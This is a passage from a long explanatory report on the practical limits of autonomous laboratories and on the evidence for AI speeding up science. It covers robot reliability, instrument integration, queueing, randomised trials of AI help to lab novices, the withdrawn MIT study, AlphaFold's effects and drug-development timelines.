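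### What robots and agents can handle at the end of 2026

The trials support rather different conclusions for different operations:

| Operation | Best evidence | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting and measuring on machines with software control | An agent's 236-command program filled a 96-well plate | Within reach |
| Moving plates between instruments | 19 stages in one run; a plate loaded into a chromatograph's drawer | Within reach after practice on site |
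| Pouring a few grams of liquid | Both dishes within 0.5 g in the fourth and fifth runs | Within reach on a familiar bench |
| Using knobs, lids, caps and doors | Hot plate set by its knob; incubator opened in one of two laboratories | Possible, but unreliable in a new place |
| Refilling vessels, changing cables, wiping up spills | An operator did these | Still manual |
| Centrifuging, filtering, extracting | None of these trials with robot arms | Not shown; special machines exist for some |
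| Days of varied work without a person nearby | None | Not shown |

Xu, Jia and colleagues calculate that the types of operation in their five tasks make up 63% of the steps in a collection of biochemistry protocols, 61% in one of inorganic syntheses and 55% in one of organic syntheses. These figures overstate what the robot can do. "Transfer" is the most common type in the biochemistry protocols, but the arm transferred liquid by pouring 25 grams to within a gram, which is far too imprecise for a biologist who needs 2 microlitres. The tasks also leave out types such as spinning, washing, filtering and purifying, and most real protocols need at least one of these.

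New standards could bring more devices into the top row of the table. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) mentions the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026. The standard proposes a common software layer that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. It would do little for equipment with only manual controls, such as a hot plate with a knob. Overall, the paper concludes that autonomous laboratories have shown the work to be feasible within set bounds, but not reliable without supervision.

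The remaining manual steps delay the work more than one would expect from their number. For *LabCompiler* (2026), experts divided 100 biological protocols into 643 units of work, and judged that the available machines could do 376 of them and that people would have to do the other 267. The average protocol therefore has almost three units that need a person, and if one comes up overnight, the robot has to wait until someone arrives.

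## What stops autonomous laboratories in daily operation

An autonomous laboratory loses time before its first experiment, while engineers get the instruments to work together, and again whenever a bottle runs empty, a sensor drifts or a furnace has to cool. Laboratories rarely publish their idle hours, but control software, methods sections and a few reporters' visits give a fair idea of where the time goes.

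### Getting the instruments to work together

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues) cites a mobile-robot workflow that took more than a year to develop and debug. If each campaign on the finished system takes five weeks less than the same work by hand, a team must run eleven campaigns to make up for a year of set-up. A team that needs only one answer may well get it sooner by hand.

Many instruments are designed to be operated by hand. In A-Lab's early days, Sisson reports, the team had to fit a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Instruments with software control are still hard to automate if every manufacturer implements that control differently. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap funded by the US Department of Energy, notes that most instruments still ship without a standard control interface,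 and that adding one afterwards takes a lot of work.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, give the example of centrifuges, some of which take a speed as their command and others a force. The two are related by

force (in multiples of gravity) = 1.118 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *r* × *N*<sup>2</sup>

where *r* is the distance from the axis in centimetres and *N* the number of turns per minute. At 3,000 turns per minute, a sample 8 cm from the axis experiences 805 times gravity, and one 16 cm away experiences 1,610 times. A program that someone moves from the small centrifuge to the large one can run without any error message and double the force on the cells.

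Even "incubate for 24 hours" is ambiguous, because the 24 hours may start with the command or once the temperature has settled. Some incubator manuals recommend allowing at least two hours for it to settle after the display reaches the set temperature.

Poor data links can also slow down a fast machine. *La Agente Óptima* describes an agent connected to RAISE, a robot that measures how drops of liquid sit on a surface and takes about one measurement a minute. The messages between them carry no identifying number, so the software must wait for each result before sending the next recipe, or it might match a result to the wrong recipe.

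Nor does the integration work end when the laboratory opens. King points out that replacing a single instrument may mean rewriting the whole workflow.

### Reagents, loading and cleaning

King also notes that technicians still open packages, load plates and replace tips for a pipetting robot. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that people at A-Lab still cleaned, restocked and dealt with hardware faults by hand.

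ScatterLab, a modular robot that makes gold nanoparticles, is one of the few systems with published figures for how long it runs without help. Its makers installed it temporarily at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, where a research team often gets only a few days. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports that the robot made seven samples without help and 56 with help. At 44 minutes per sample, that is about five hours without help and 41 hours with it. If seven samples was its longest unassisted run, someone had to step in at least seven times for it to make 56.

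At 17 minutes per sample, ScatterLab could in theory work unattended for almost six days, making about 500 samples before its ten-litre waste container was full. The difference between five hours and six days shows how poorly a theoretical figure predicts the performance of a first installation that has not been debugged for long.

Chemicals can also spoil before they run out. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani describe one of their droplet reactors, which could run for a month without stopping for cleaning. But one ingredient decomposed within two days, so someone had to make a fresh batch every other day.

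A robot can take over some of the refilling. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, a machine called Barty pumps dye from large vessels into the small reservoirs of a colour-mixing robot. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023) report that the system ran for 8 hours and 12 minutes without a person and mixed 128 colours. It spent 3 hours and 2 minutes of that time, or 37%, moving plates between instruments.

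During the run, the machines carried out 387 commands without an error. Each command must succeed about 99.8% of the time for a run that long to have even a 50% chance of finishing without an error. This was the team's best run, so the usual reliability may have been lower. Most failures occurred when an instrument received or processed a command, so better grippers alone would not have prevented them.

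### When a rack jams at night

A-Lab runs at night without anyone in the room. According to Sisson, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it. A sleeping graduate student then gets an email and a Slack alert, and can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault.

*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind this arrangement. When a task needs a person, for example to free a robot arm or replace consumables, the software sends a request and waits until someone marks the problem as solved. It also tracks where every sample is, which helps the person fixing the problem.

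How much a night-time fault costs depends on whether anyone can fix it before morning. If faults occur at random, *m* hours apart on average, and each one stops the laboratory until the staff return, then the expected working time in a 16-hour night is

*m* × (1 − *e*<sup>−16/*m*</sup>)

A laboratory that has a fault every five hours works for only 4.8 of the 16 hours, while one that has a fault every 48 hours works for 13.6. If someone can quickly fix half of the first laboratory's faults from home, a fault that needs a visit occurs every ten hours, and the working time rises to 8 hours.

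Cameras and software commands can't pick up a dropped vial, so *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* tests letting people steer the robot arm remotely. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California staged three faults: a vial transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a vial that had fallen over. Volunteers watched through a camera on the arm's wrist and steered with a knob that moves in all directions. They tended to finish sooner when keys controlled some of the rotations than when the knob controlled every movement. The trial had few participants and did not measure how much working time such repairs would save in a real laboratory.

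### Faults that raise no alarm

A silent failure is harder to notice than a stopped robot. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on a monitoring system for pipetting robots, warns that the effects of such a failure spread in a closed loop, because the optimiser uses the false result to choose the next experiments.

If a blocked needle adds no catalyst to a recipe that would have given an 80% yield, the instrument records zero and the optimiser then avoids similar recipes too. *AI for Science in Space* recommends recording such a case as a failed operation rather than a poor result. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) finds that physical problems, including clogged dispensers and liquids that set too early, cause autonomous campaigns to fail more often than a slightly inferior optimiser does.

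Measurements can also drift. Yang and colleagues note that manufacturers commonly recommend checking the temperature and carbon dioxide sensors of cell incubators about once a year. Between checks, the display may show the intended values even though the actual conditions are wrong for the cells.

Instrument drift is especially easy to mistake for progress in a self-driving laboratory because the optimiser tries its best recipes last. If an instrument's readings rise by 0.5% a day, the same sample will seem 10% better after 20 days. Measuring one reference sample every day would reveal the drift, but would take some instrument time.

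*La Agente Óptima* reports that its agent itself detected and corrected a measurement failure midway through a campaign. The agent was using RAISE to bring a drop's contact angle, which measures how far the drop spreads, to within one degree of 65°. The angle then fell from 71.4° to 67.8°, and the agent concluded, correctly according to its makers, that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target.

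### Queues for people and instruments

The time people spend thinking also delays experiments. *La Agente Óptima* cites a catalyst campaign of 160 experiments in which the human team spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, or 13 minutes per experiment. With a language model, the reasoning took about one hour in total and experiments were completed twice as fast. But the model tried only a narrow range of mixtures and made errors that only human inspection caught. The human team's catalyst was also more active on average than those from two runs with the model.

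Shared instruments create another kind of queue. In the simplest model, jobs of varying length arrive at random at a single instrument, which is busy for a share *u* of the time. A job then waits on average

average job length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

An expensive instrument has to be busy to earn back its cost, but the busier it is, the longer a closed-loop campaign waits for it in each round. If jobs take an hour, the wait is one hour when the instrument is busy half the time and nine hours when it is busy 90% of the time. A 12-round campaign would spend 12 hours in the queue in the first case and four and a half days in the second. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that experiments in cloud laboratories often wait for instruments. In Ginkgo's campaign with GPT-5, some plates stayed in the incubator ten extra hours because the laboratory was busy.

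Good scheduling can recover part of this time. One type of plate reader, which measures the light from small wells, may need 12 hours to cool down between a warm test and a cool one. Alternating five times would waste 60 hours, but running all the cool tests first would avoid the wait. A-Lab's software reserves a furnace for the whole heating period but the robot arm only for loading and unloading, so the arm can handle other samples in between.

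### Waiting that no robot shortens

A-Lab's later work on solid battery materials used an even longer heating schedule than its first campaign. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes heating the samples by 2 °C a minute to 300 °C, then by 5 °C a minute to 1,100 °C, and holding them there for 12 hours. This schedule takes 17 hours, and the furnace must then cool to 300 °C before its door opens.

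A furnace on such a schedule can handle one batch a day. A-Lab's first campaign used four furnaces that held eight samples each, so it could produce at most 32 samples a day, even if the robots did everything else instantly. More furnaces would raise the output, but each round would still take most of a day. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) reports that A-Lab's line for air-sensitive materials runs two furnaces in parallel and also holds samples at the top temperature for 12 hours.

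Waiting for cells to grow or batteries to age sets similar limits. Adam's yeast experiments typically took four days. Testing a battery over 1,000 charge-discharge cycles of four hours each takes 167 days, and testing more batteries in parallel does not shorten that time.

Chemists can sometimes avoid a wait by changing the process. To automate the synthesis of tiny catalyst crystals, a team at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado redesigned the reaction to run in a continuous flow of liquid, rather than building a robot to imitate a chemist with a flask. *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery at National Laboratory* (Squires, 2026), the laboratory's own account, also reports that spectroscopic measurements now take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, down from 60 to 90 minutes. The article calls this a roughly 1,000-fold reduction, but its figures imply at least 12,000-fold. Either way,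 measurement now takes up almost none of the cycle time, so further gains must come from other steps. Scientists still do the analysis and test the catalysts.

### What laboratories report about their operation

Volk and Abolhasani proposed a standard set of figures in 2024 so that readers could compare laboratories. Five of them concern daily operation:

| Metric | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
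| Degree of autonomy | Which steps of the loop need a person | ScatterLab: closed loop |
| Operating lifetime | How long the system runs with and without help, in practice and in theory | Droplet reactor: two days without help, up to a month with it |
| Throughput | Samples or measurements per hour, in practice and in theory | Same reactor: about 100 an hour in practice, over 1,200 in theory |
| Precision | Spread of results when the same experiment is repeated | Ginkgo: typically 17% of the average after adjustments |
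| Material use | Amount per experiment, including cleaning | Four published studies: 0.06 to 0.2 ml per sample |

One recommended way to measure precision fairly is to alternate the repeated experiment with randomly chosen ones. Repeating the same experiment several times in a row can make the system look more consistent than it will be in a real campaign, where the conditions keep changing.

Few papers followed this advice before it was published. Of the 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani examined, 71% gave no data on precision and 65% did not compare their algorithm with another. None gave figures for the range of conditions the system could reach. The sample was small, and reporting may have improved since, as ScatterLab's figures suggest. But *Return on Experiment* (2026) finds that evaluations still focus on the best yield and the number of experiments, and proposes measuring the information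 gained per unit of cost.

Ginsburg and colleagues suggest two more metrics, the longest time a system runs without a person and the largest number of commands it completes without one. Slow steps lengthen the time without making the system more reliable, so the two should be reported together. Neither measures uptime, the share of planned hours in which a laboratory works, so a laboratory could score well on both in one night and spend the rest of the month under repair.

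A-Lab's long-term record gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. Fei and colleagues report about 3,500 samples over a year and a half, or 6.4 a day. A-Lab tested 21 recipes a day in its 17-day campaign, and Berkeley Lab has given its output as 100 to 200 samples a day. The long-term average is less than a third of the campaign's rate and about 3% to 6% of the advertised one. It is probably the most realistic of the three figures for a research programme that lasts years, but it doesn't measure uptime, because some of the idle time may have gone into improving the equipment or deciding what to make next.

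### Capacity in use and capacity announced

Most public information about the largest facilities comes from the organisations that run them. Huerta and colleagues, for example, describe both Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry and the company Lila Sciences, and their co-authors include employees of both. They also describe seven self-driving laboratories built by Sargent and colleagues, whose fields match those of the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium. PNNL reports on its own Autonomy Studio. The table separates what these places have from what they plan:

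| Organisation | Built or in use | Planned or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration Consortium, Toronto | Seven laboratories, from inorganic materials to scale-up | Not stated |
| AI Science Foundry, Carnegie Mellon | 60,000 square feet (about 5,600 m²), over 80 major instruments | Not stated |
| PNNL | A robot that takes samples to a microscope; a platform for growing microbes without oxygen | A self-driving laboratory for critical minerals; autonomy in every experiment within five years |
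| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Automated flow synthesis, with settings that people choose | A closed loop; thousands of catalyst samples a day |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | 580 plates in the GPT-5 campaign, by OpenAI's count (480 in the paper's results section) | Not stated |
| Lila Sciences | Reports better mRNA therapies and hydrogen catalysts | "AI science factories", with about $500 million raised |
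| Periodic Labs | Little published evidence | Closed-loop materials discovery, with $300 million raised |

Apart from Ginkgo's plates, nothing in the middle column, including floor space and instruments, shows how much a facility produces or how many hours it works. The sums that the two private companies have raised don't show what an experiment costs. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who give these sums, add that several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence.

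Governments are also announcing programmes. The US National Science Foundation has a $100 million initiative for a network of programmable cloud laboratories, and the federal Genesis Mission includes robotic laboratories. China's "AI+" action plan calls for upgrading major scientific facilities with AI, according to Yang and colleagues. It will take some time to see how much laboratory capacity comes from these plans and budgets.

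### Standards, cheaper machines and experiments as code

The most obvious remedy for incompatible instruments is a common language. SiLA 2, a standard for controlling laboratory devices, defines commands that don't depend on the manufacturer. The Model Context Protocol lets an AI agent find and use software tools, and engineers can add it on top of SiLA 2 without replacing existing controls. *UniLabOS* (2025) proposes an operating system for autonomous laboratories.

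Progress on connecting autonomous laboratories has been slow. In 2025, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues set 14 milestones for this work, including common instrument interfaces. A year later, they rated none as complete, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as overtaken by events. They think hardware is improving more slowly than software. Common interfaces let software send standard commands to instruments, but those commands can't rearrange a bench that engineers built for one experiment.

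Modular equipment is meant to make it easier to switch a laboratory from one experiment to another. Argonne's colour-mixing system used five of the ten modules in a shared set, and other experiments use the same modules for tasks such as growing cells. Each module has its own software description, so researchers can combine modules into a new workflow without starting from scratch. The colour-mixing system's eight-hour run shows that such a system can be reliable, but Ginsburg and colleagues don't report how long it takes to switch between experiments. Bai and colleagues' agent plans the layout before anyone moves the equipment. In a simulated glovebox (a sealed cabinet for materials that air would damage), it tried different positions for the machines and compared how long the robot would take to move between them.

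Cheaper machines would let more laboratories own a robot instead of queueing for one. RoboChem-Flex combines simple robots, custom syringe pumps and interchangeable flow reactors. In a five-day campaign, the agent from *La Agente Óptima* used it to raise a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. The campaign cost less than one directed by people, even including the considerable cost of running the language model, and it used much less starting material. A technician still had to confirm that the vials were in the right places before the chemistry could begin. This was a single comparison, so it can't establish how much other laboratories would save.

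Yang and colleagues want scientists to write experiments as code that describes the desired result and leaves the device commands to software. Before a run, the software checks that the instructions are possible and safe. During the run, it monitors the instruments, and if one fails, it can pause, retry or alert a person. The same description could run on different equipment if someone has written the drivers.

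The old program for Clio, a battery-electrolyte robot, always measured density and viscosity as well as conductivity, and leaving out a step meant rewriting the code. With new software, the team could request conductivity alone for six concentrations of lithium sulphate in water. Conductivity was highest at 2.15 moles per kilogram, and the measurements agreed with earlier studies. Skipping the other measurements must have saved time and material, but the team did not report how much, or how many hours it had spent converting the laboratory.

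## Trials of AI assistance for people doing laboratory research

For most reported campaigns, including the five-week search for a catalyst, the time the work would have taken without AI is only an estimate.

A randomised trial replaces that estimate with a measurement. Researchers divide people, teams or projects by lot into a group that gets AI and a group that doesn't, and then calculate

effect of AI = average result with AI − average result without AI

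When a trial assigns AI at random, talented people are equally likely to end up in either group, so only AI or chance can explain a difference in results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that trials in controlled settings make it easier to isolate a cause, while trials in real workplaces give results that apply better to ordinary work.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

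*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether language models help beginners acquire biological skills that someone could misuse. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods.

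An independent statistician assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, with a goal for each but no instructions or teacher. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

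| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

*P* is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI makes no difference. The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but it could easily have missed a real one. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

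The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, but the trial had several tasks and two ways of counting participants, so one *P* value of 0.025 would not be very surprising even if AI had no effect. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as finishing at the end of the trial, so part of the difference comes from more people succeeding rather than people working faster.

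Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial because so few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

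### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video shows how to do something. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less confident that the models were useful, while the people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

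But the models also gave bad advice. In one core task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting at the bench. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41%, rather than 21%. Those 29 may have been more careful workers, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to the same rate. Still, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and a repeat of the trial might well show a larger benefit.

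AI seems to help novices much more when a task involves no hands-on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

In an earlier ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed a three-day experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded. If AI made no difference, chance would put the AI group at least that far ahead half the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. The pilot was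 more useful for showing how people and AI work together than for measuring how much AI helps. In preparatory tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see the equipment repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that didn't exist.

### Why novices are a poor guide to professionals

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of AI than novices because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. But experts also have less to gain from advice they already know, and trials with programmers give this view some support. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises three trials in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and the less experienced developers gained more. In another trial, experienced developers working on familiar software took about 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. It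 is therefore hard to predict from a trial with students whether AI would help or hinder a professional chemist.

The trial also took so long that the models it tested were old by the time its results appeared. Four new leading models came out while the novices were still at work, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's post, by one of the trial's authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year.

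The participants also did everything by hand and worked towards results that specialists already knew how to get. The trial therefore measured whether AI can teach existing methods, and did not test robots or whether AI helps people make discoveries.

### The paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, a much more relevant trial seemed to exist. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large, unnamed US company. The paper claimed that the company had introduced an AI tool for designing materials in three waves from May 2022 and had assigned research teams to the waves at random. Teams that already had the tool could then be compared with teams still waiting for it.

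The paper claimed that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The output of the best scientists supposedly almost doubled, while the bottom third gained little. If true, this would have been direct evidence that slow later steps do not cancel out the gains from faster design, at least up to the prototype stage.

The paper became influential before any journal had published it. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists *The Economist*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited it. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had advised on it, and Acemoglu had just won a Nobel Prize.

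The two then developed doubts and reported them to the university, which began a confidential review in February 2025. In MIT Economics' *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published that May, the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. It did not disclose the review's findings, citing student privacy laws.

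In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation, which Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* quotes. Two large materials companies, Corning and 3M, told the newspaper that they had neither run such an experiment nor given Toner-Rodgers data. The newspaper also reported that he had told other students in a group chat that he faked the agreement giving him permission to use a company's data.

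None of the paper's figures can count as evidence, including the often repeated finding that AI helps the best scientists most. Without them, the true effect is unmeasured and could still be large. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published trial that randomly assigns professional experimental scientists to use AI and measures what their laboratories produce.

### AlphaFold as a natural experiment

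The best substitute for a trial is a natural experiment, in which an event that researchers did not arrange changes conditions for one group but not another. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. Determining one structure experimentally can take months or years and cost around $100,000. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examined what professional scientists did after the release.

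Hill and Stein found that structural biologists kept producing experimental structures at almost the same rate. Many now start from AlphaFold's prediction when they turn their measurements into a model, so the program assists with the experiment instead of replacing it. Hill and Stein point out that this may partly reflect what the scientists were trained to do and prefer doing.

Hill and Stein then compared research on two groups of proteins. About 8% of the 570,000 proteins in their main database already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little information about them. It predicted structures for the rest, which had none before. After the release, basic research on the newly predicted proteins grew by 16 to 25% relative to the others. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* adds that the increase exceeded 35% by 2024. Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug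 research, but those data are noisy and omit most private company research.

The relative increase doesn't have to mean more research overall. Suppose each group of proteins would have had 100 papers, but scientists write ten papers on the new group instead of the old one. The new group then has 110 papers and the old one 90, a relative gain of 22% even though the total is unchanged. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also find a change of direction. They report that a long decline in experimental work on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release.

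Google DeepMind (2025) cites an increase of over 40% in the novel experimental structures that AlphaFold users submit. The figure comes from an Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which Google DeepMind supported and which measured associations. Scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to do so. Some of the 40% may therefore be a difference that existed before these scientists started using AlphaFold.

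### What working scientists do with AI

One very large randomised trial involved professional scientists, but it tested help with their manuscripts rather than with laboratory work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emailed scientists AI-written feedback on their new papers, covering about half of the 31,000 papers in the trial. Within a month, these scientists had posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group. Revisions were rare, so this amounts to five extra per 1,000 papers, and a revision isn't necessarily an improvement.

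Surveys and usage data suggest that AI is speeding up the steps around the experiment. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of their scientific use. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey probably included too many frequent AI users, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Still, the answers are what we would expect if AI had shortened the design step but not the others.

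### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would give each research project to two comparable professional teams and randomly choose which one gets AI. The organisers would choose the projects beforehand, each with a measurable goal, such as a catalyst that reaches a certain yield and keeps it for 500 hours. They would also have to specify which effect they want to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the popular label "uplift study" because the label doesn't specify the effect being measured.

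Timing would start when a team receives the project and stop when an independent laboratory that does not know which team had AI has repeated the result. Stopping at the team's own announcement would reward teams for reaching wrong results quickly. Under that rule, A-Lab's time would have been 17 days, for 41 compounds claimed to be novel. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* describes a trial with 69 programmers and students in which AI more than doubled how much of a task people completed, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%.

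Each team would record its number of experiments, the length of each round and the total calendar time, including set-up. The analysis would include failed projects. To separate the effect of AI from that of robots, which the Ginkgo campaign did not do, the trial would need four groups: AI and robots, AI alone, robots alone, and neither. This would double the number of teams.

Even the simple version with two groups would be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an *r*-fold speed-up at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

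teams per group = 15.7 × (*s* / ln *r*)<sup>2</sup>

where *s* is the spread of the logarithm of project times. If about two thirds of projects finish within a factor of two of the typical time, *s* is 0.69. Detecting a twofold speed-up then takes about 16 teams per group, and detecting a speed-up of 1.25 takes about 150. Giving the same project to both kinds of team halves these numbers if half of the variance comes from some projects being harder than others. With three scientists per team and a year per project, that is still about 50 scientist-years for the large effect and 450 for the small one. METR adds that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success in novel research is harder to define.

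A company that is introducing an AI system anyway could test its effect more cheaply by choosing at random which teams receive it first. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have used this design, which is sound if the experiment really takes place. The company would have to register its plan in advance, let outsiders inspect the data, and wait long enough before giving the system to the last teams. If projects take two years and the last teams get the system after one, no team finishes a project without AI, and the comparison can't show how much calendar time AI saves.

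## How long whole projects take, from idea to drug or product

Without a randomised trial, the best evidence on calendar time comes from the histories of individual projects. Drugs are the easiest to follow because their makers announce each step and register the clinical trials. They are also a hard test for AI, because clinical trials take up most of a drug's development time and start after chemists have chosen the molecule.

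### The stages of a drug project

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists make and test compounds that act on it until they have a development candidate, the one compound they want to test in people. Animal studies must then show that it is safe enough to try. In the United States, the company submits the results in an Investigational New Drug (IND) application, so drug developers call these studies "IND-enabling". Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group, phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and phase 3 trials check this in many more patients.

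| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | Where AI and robots help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to development candidate | 3.5 to 5 years | No agreed figure | Choosing targets, designing and testing compounds |
| IND-enabling studies | About 1 year | No agreed figure | Predicting toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 8.3 years for all the trials | 52% | Little so far |
| Phase 2 | Included above | 28.9% | Choosing patients and hospitals |
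| Phase 3 and approval | Included above | About 54% | Choosing patients and hospitals |

The success rates for phases 1 and 2 come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, and the last success rate follows from that paper's overall rate of 8.1%. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives the 8.3 years as a median and puts the whole path from target to approval at 10 to 15 years. Estimates for the first row differ. GeneOnline reports that Recursion, an AI drug company, compares itself with an industry average of 42 months, while *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives four to five years. The year for animal studies is a rough estimate.

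With the 42-month figure, a typical project takes

3.5 + 1 + 8.3 = 12.8 years

If AI halves the 4.5 years before the trials, the project takes about 10.5 years, or 18% less. Clinical trials are the slow step, so Amdahl's law again limits the gain. Even if AI eliminated the 4.5 years entirely, the project would still take 8.3 years, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

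Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico's software picked out the protein TNIK from data on patients' tissue, then generated molecules to block it. Getting from this protein to an optimised molecule took about 18 months, and the first trial began in 2021.

*AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes the early phase 2 trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

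That is encouraging for a disease in which lungs normally only get worse. But each group had about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Seven patients, four of whom were also taking an approved drug for the disease, stopped treatment because of liver problems. Only 67% of the highest-dose group finished the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group.

The phase 3 trial is to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, and called this the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. Whether it is first depends on the definition, because Generate:Biomedicines had already begun phase 3 testing of GB-0895, an asthma antibody that it says it engineered with AI, in December 2025.

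If four to five years is the right baseline, AI saved rentosertib roughly three years. The drug then took about five years to go from its first trial to its first phase 3 patient. Even if all 320 patients had started on the first day, treatment would not finish until September 2027, and the time needed to recruit them will surely make it later.

### REC-1245 and the question of when the clock started

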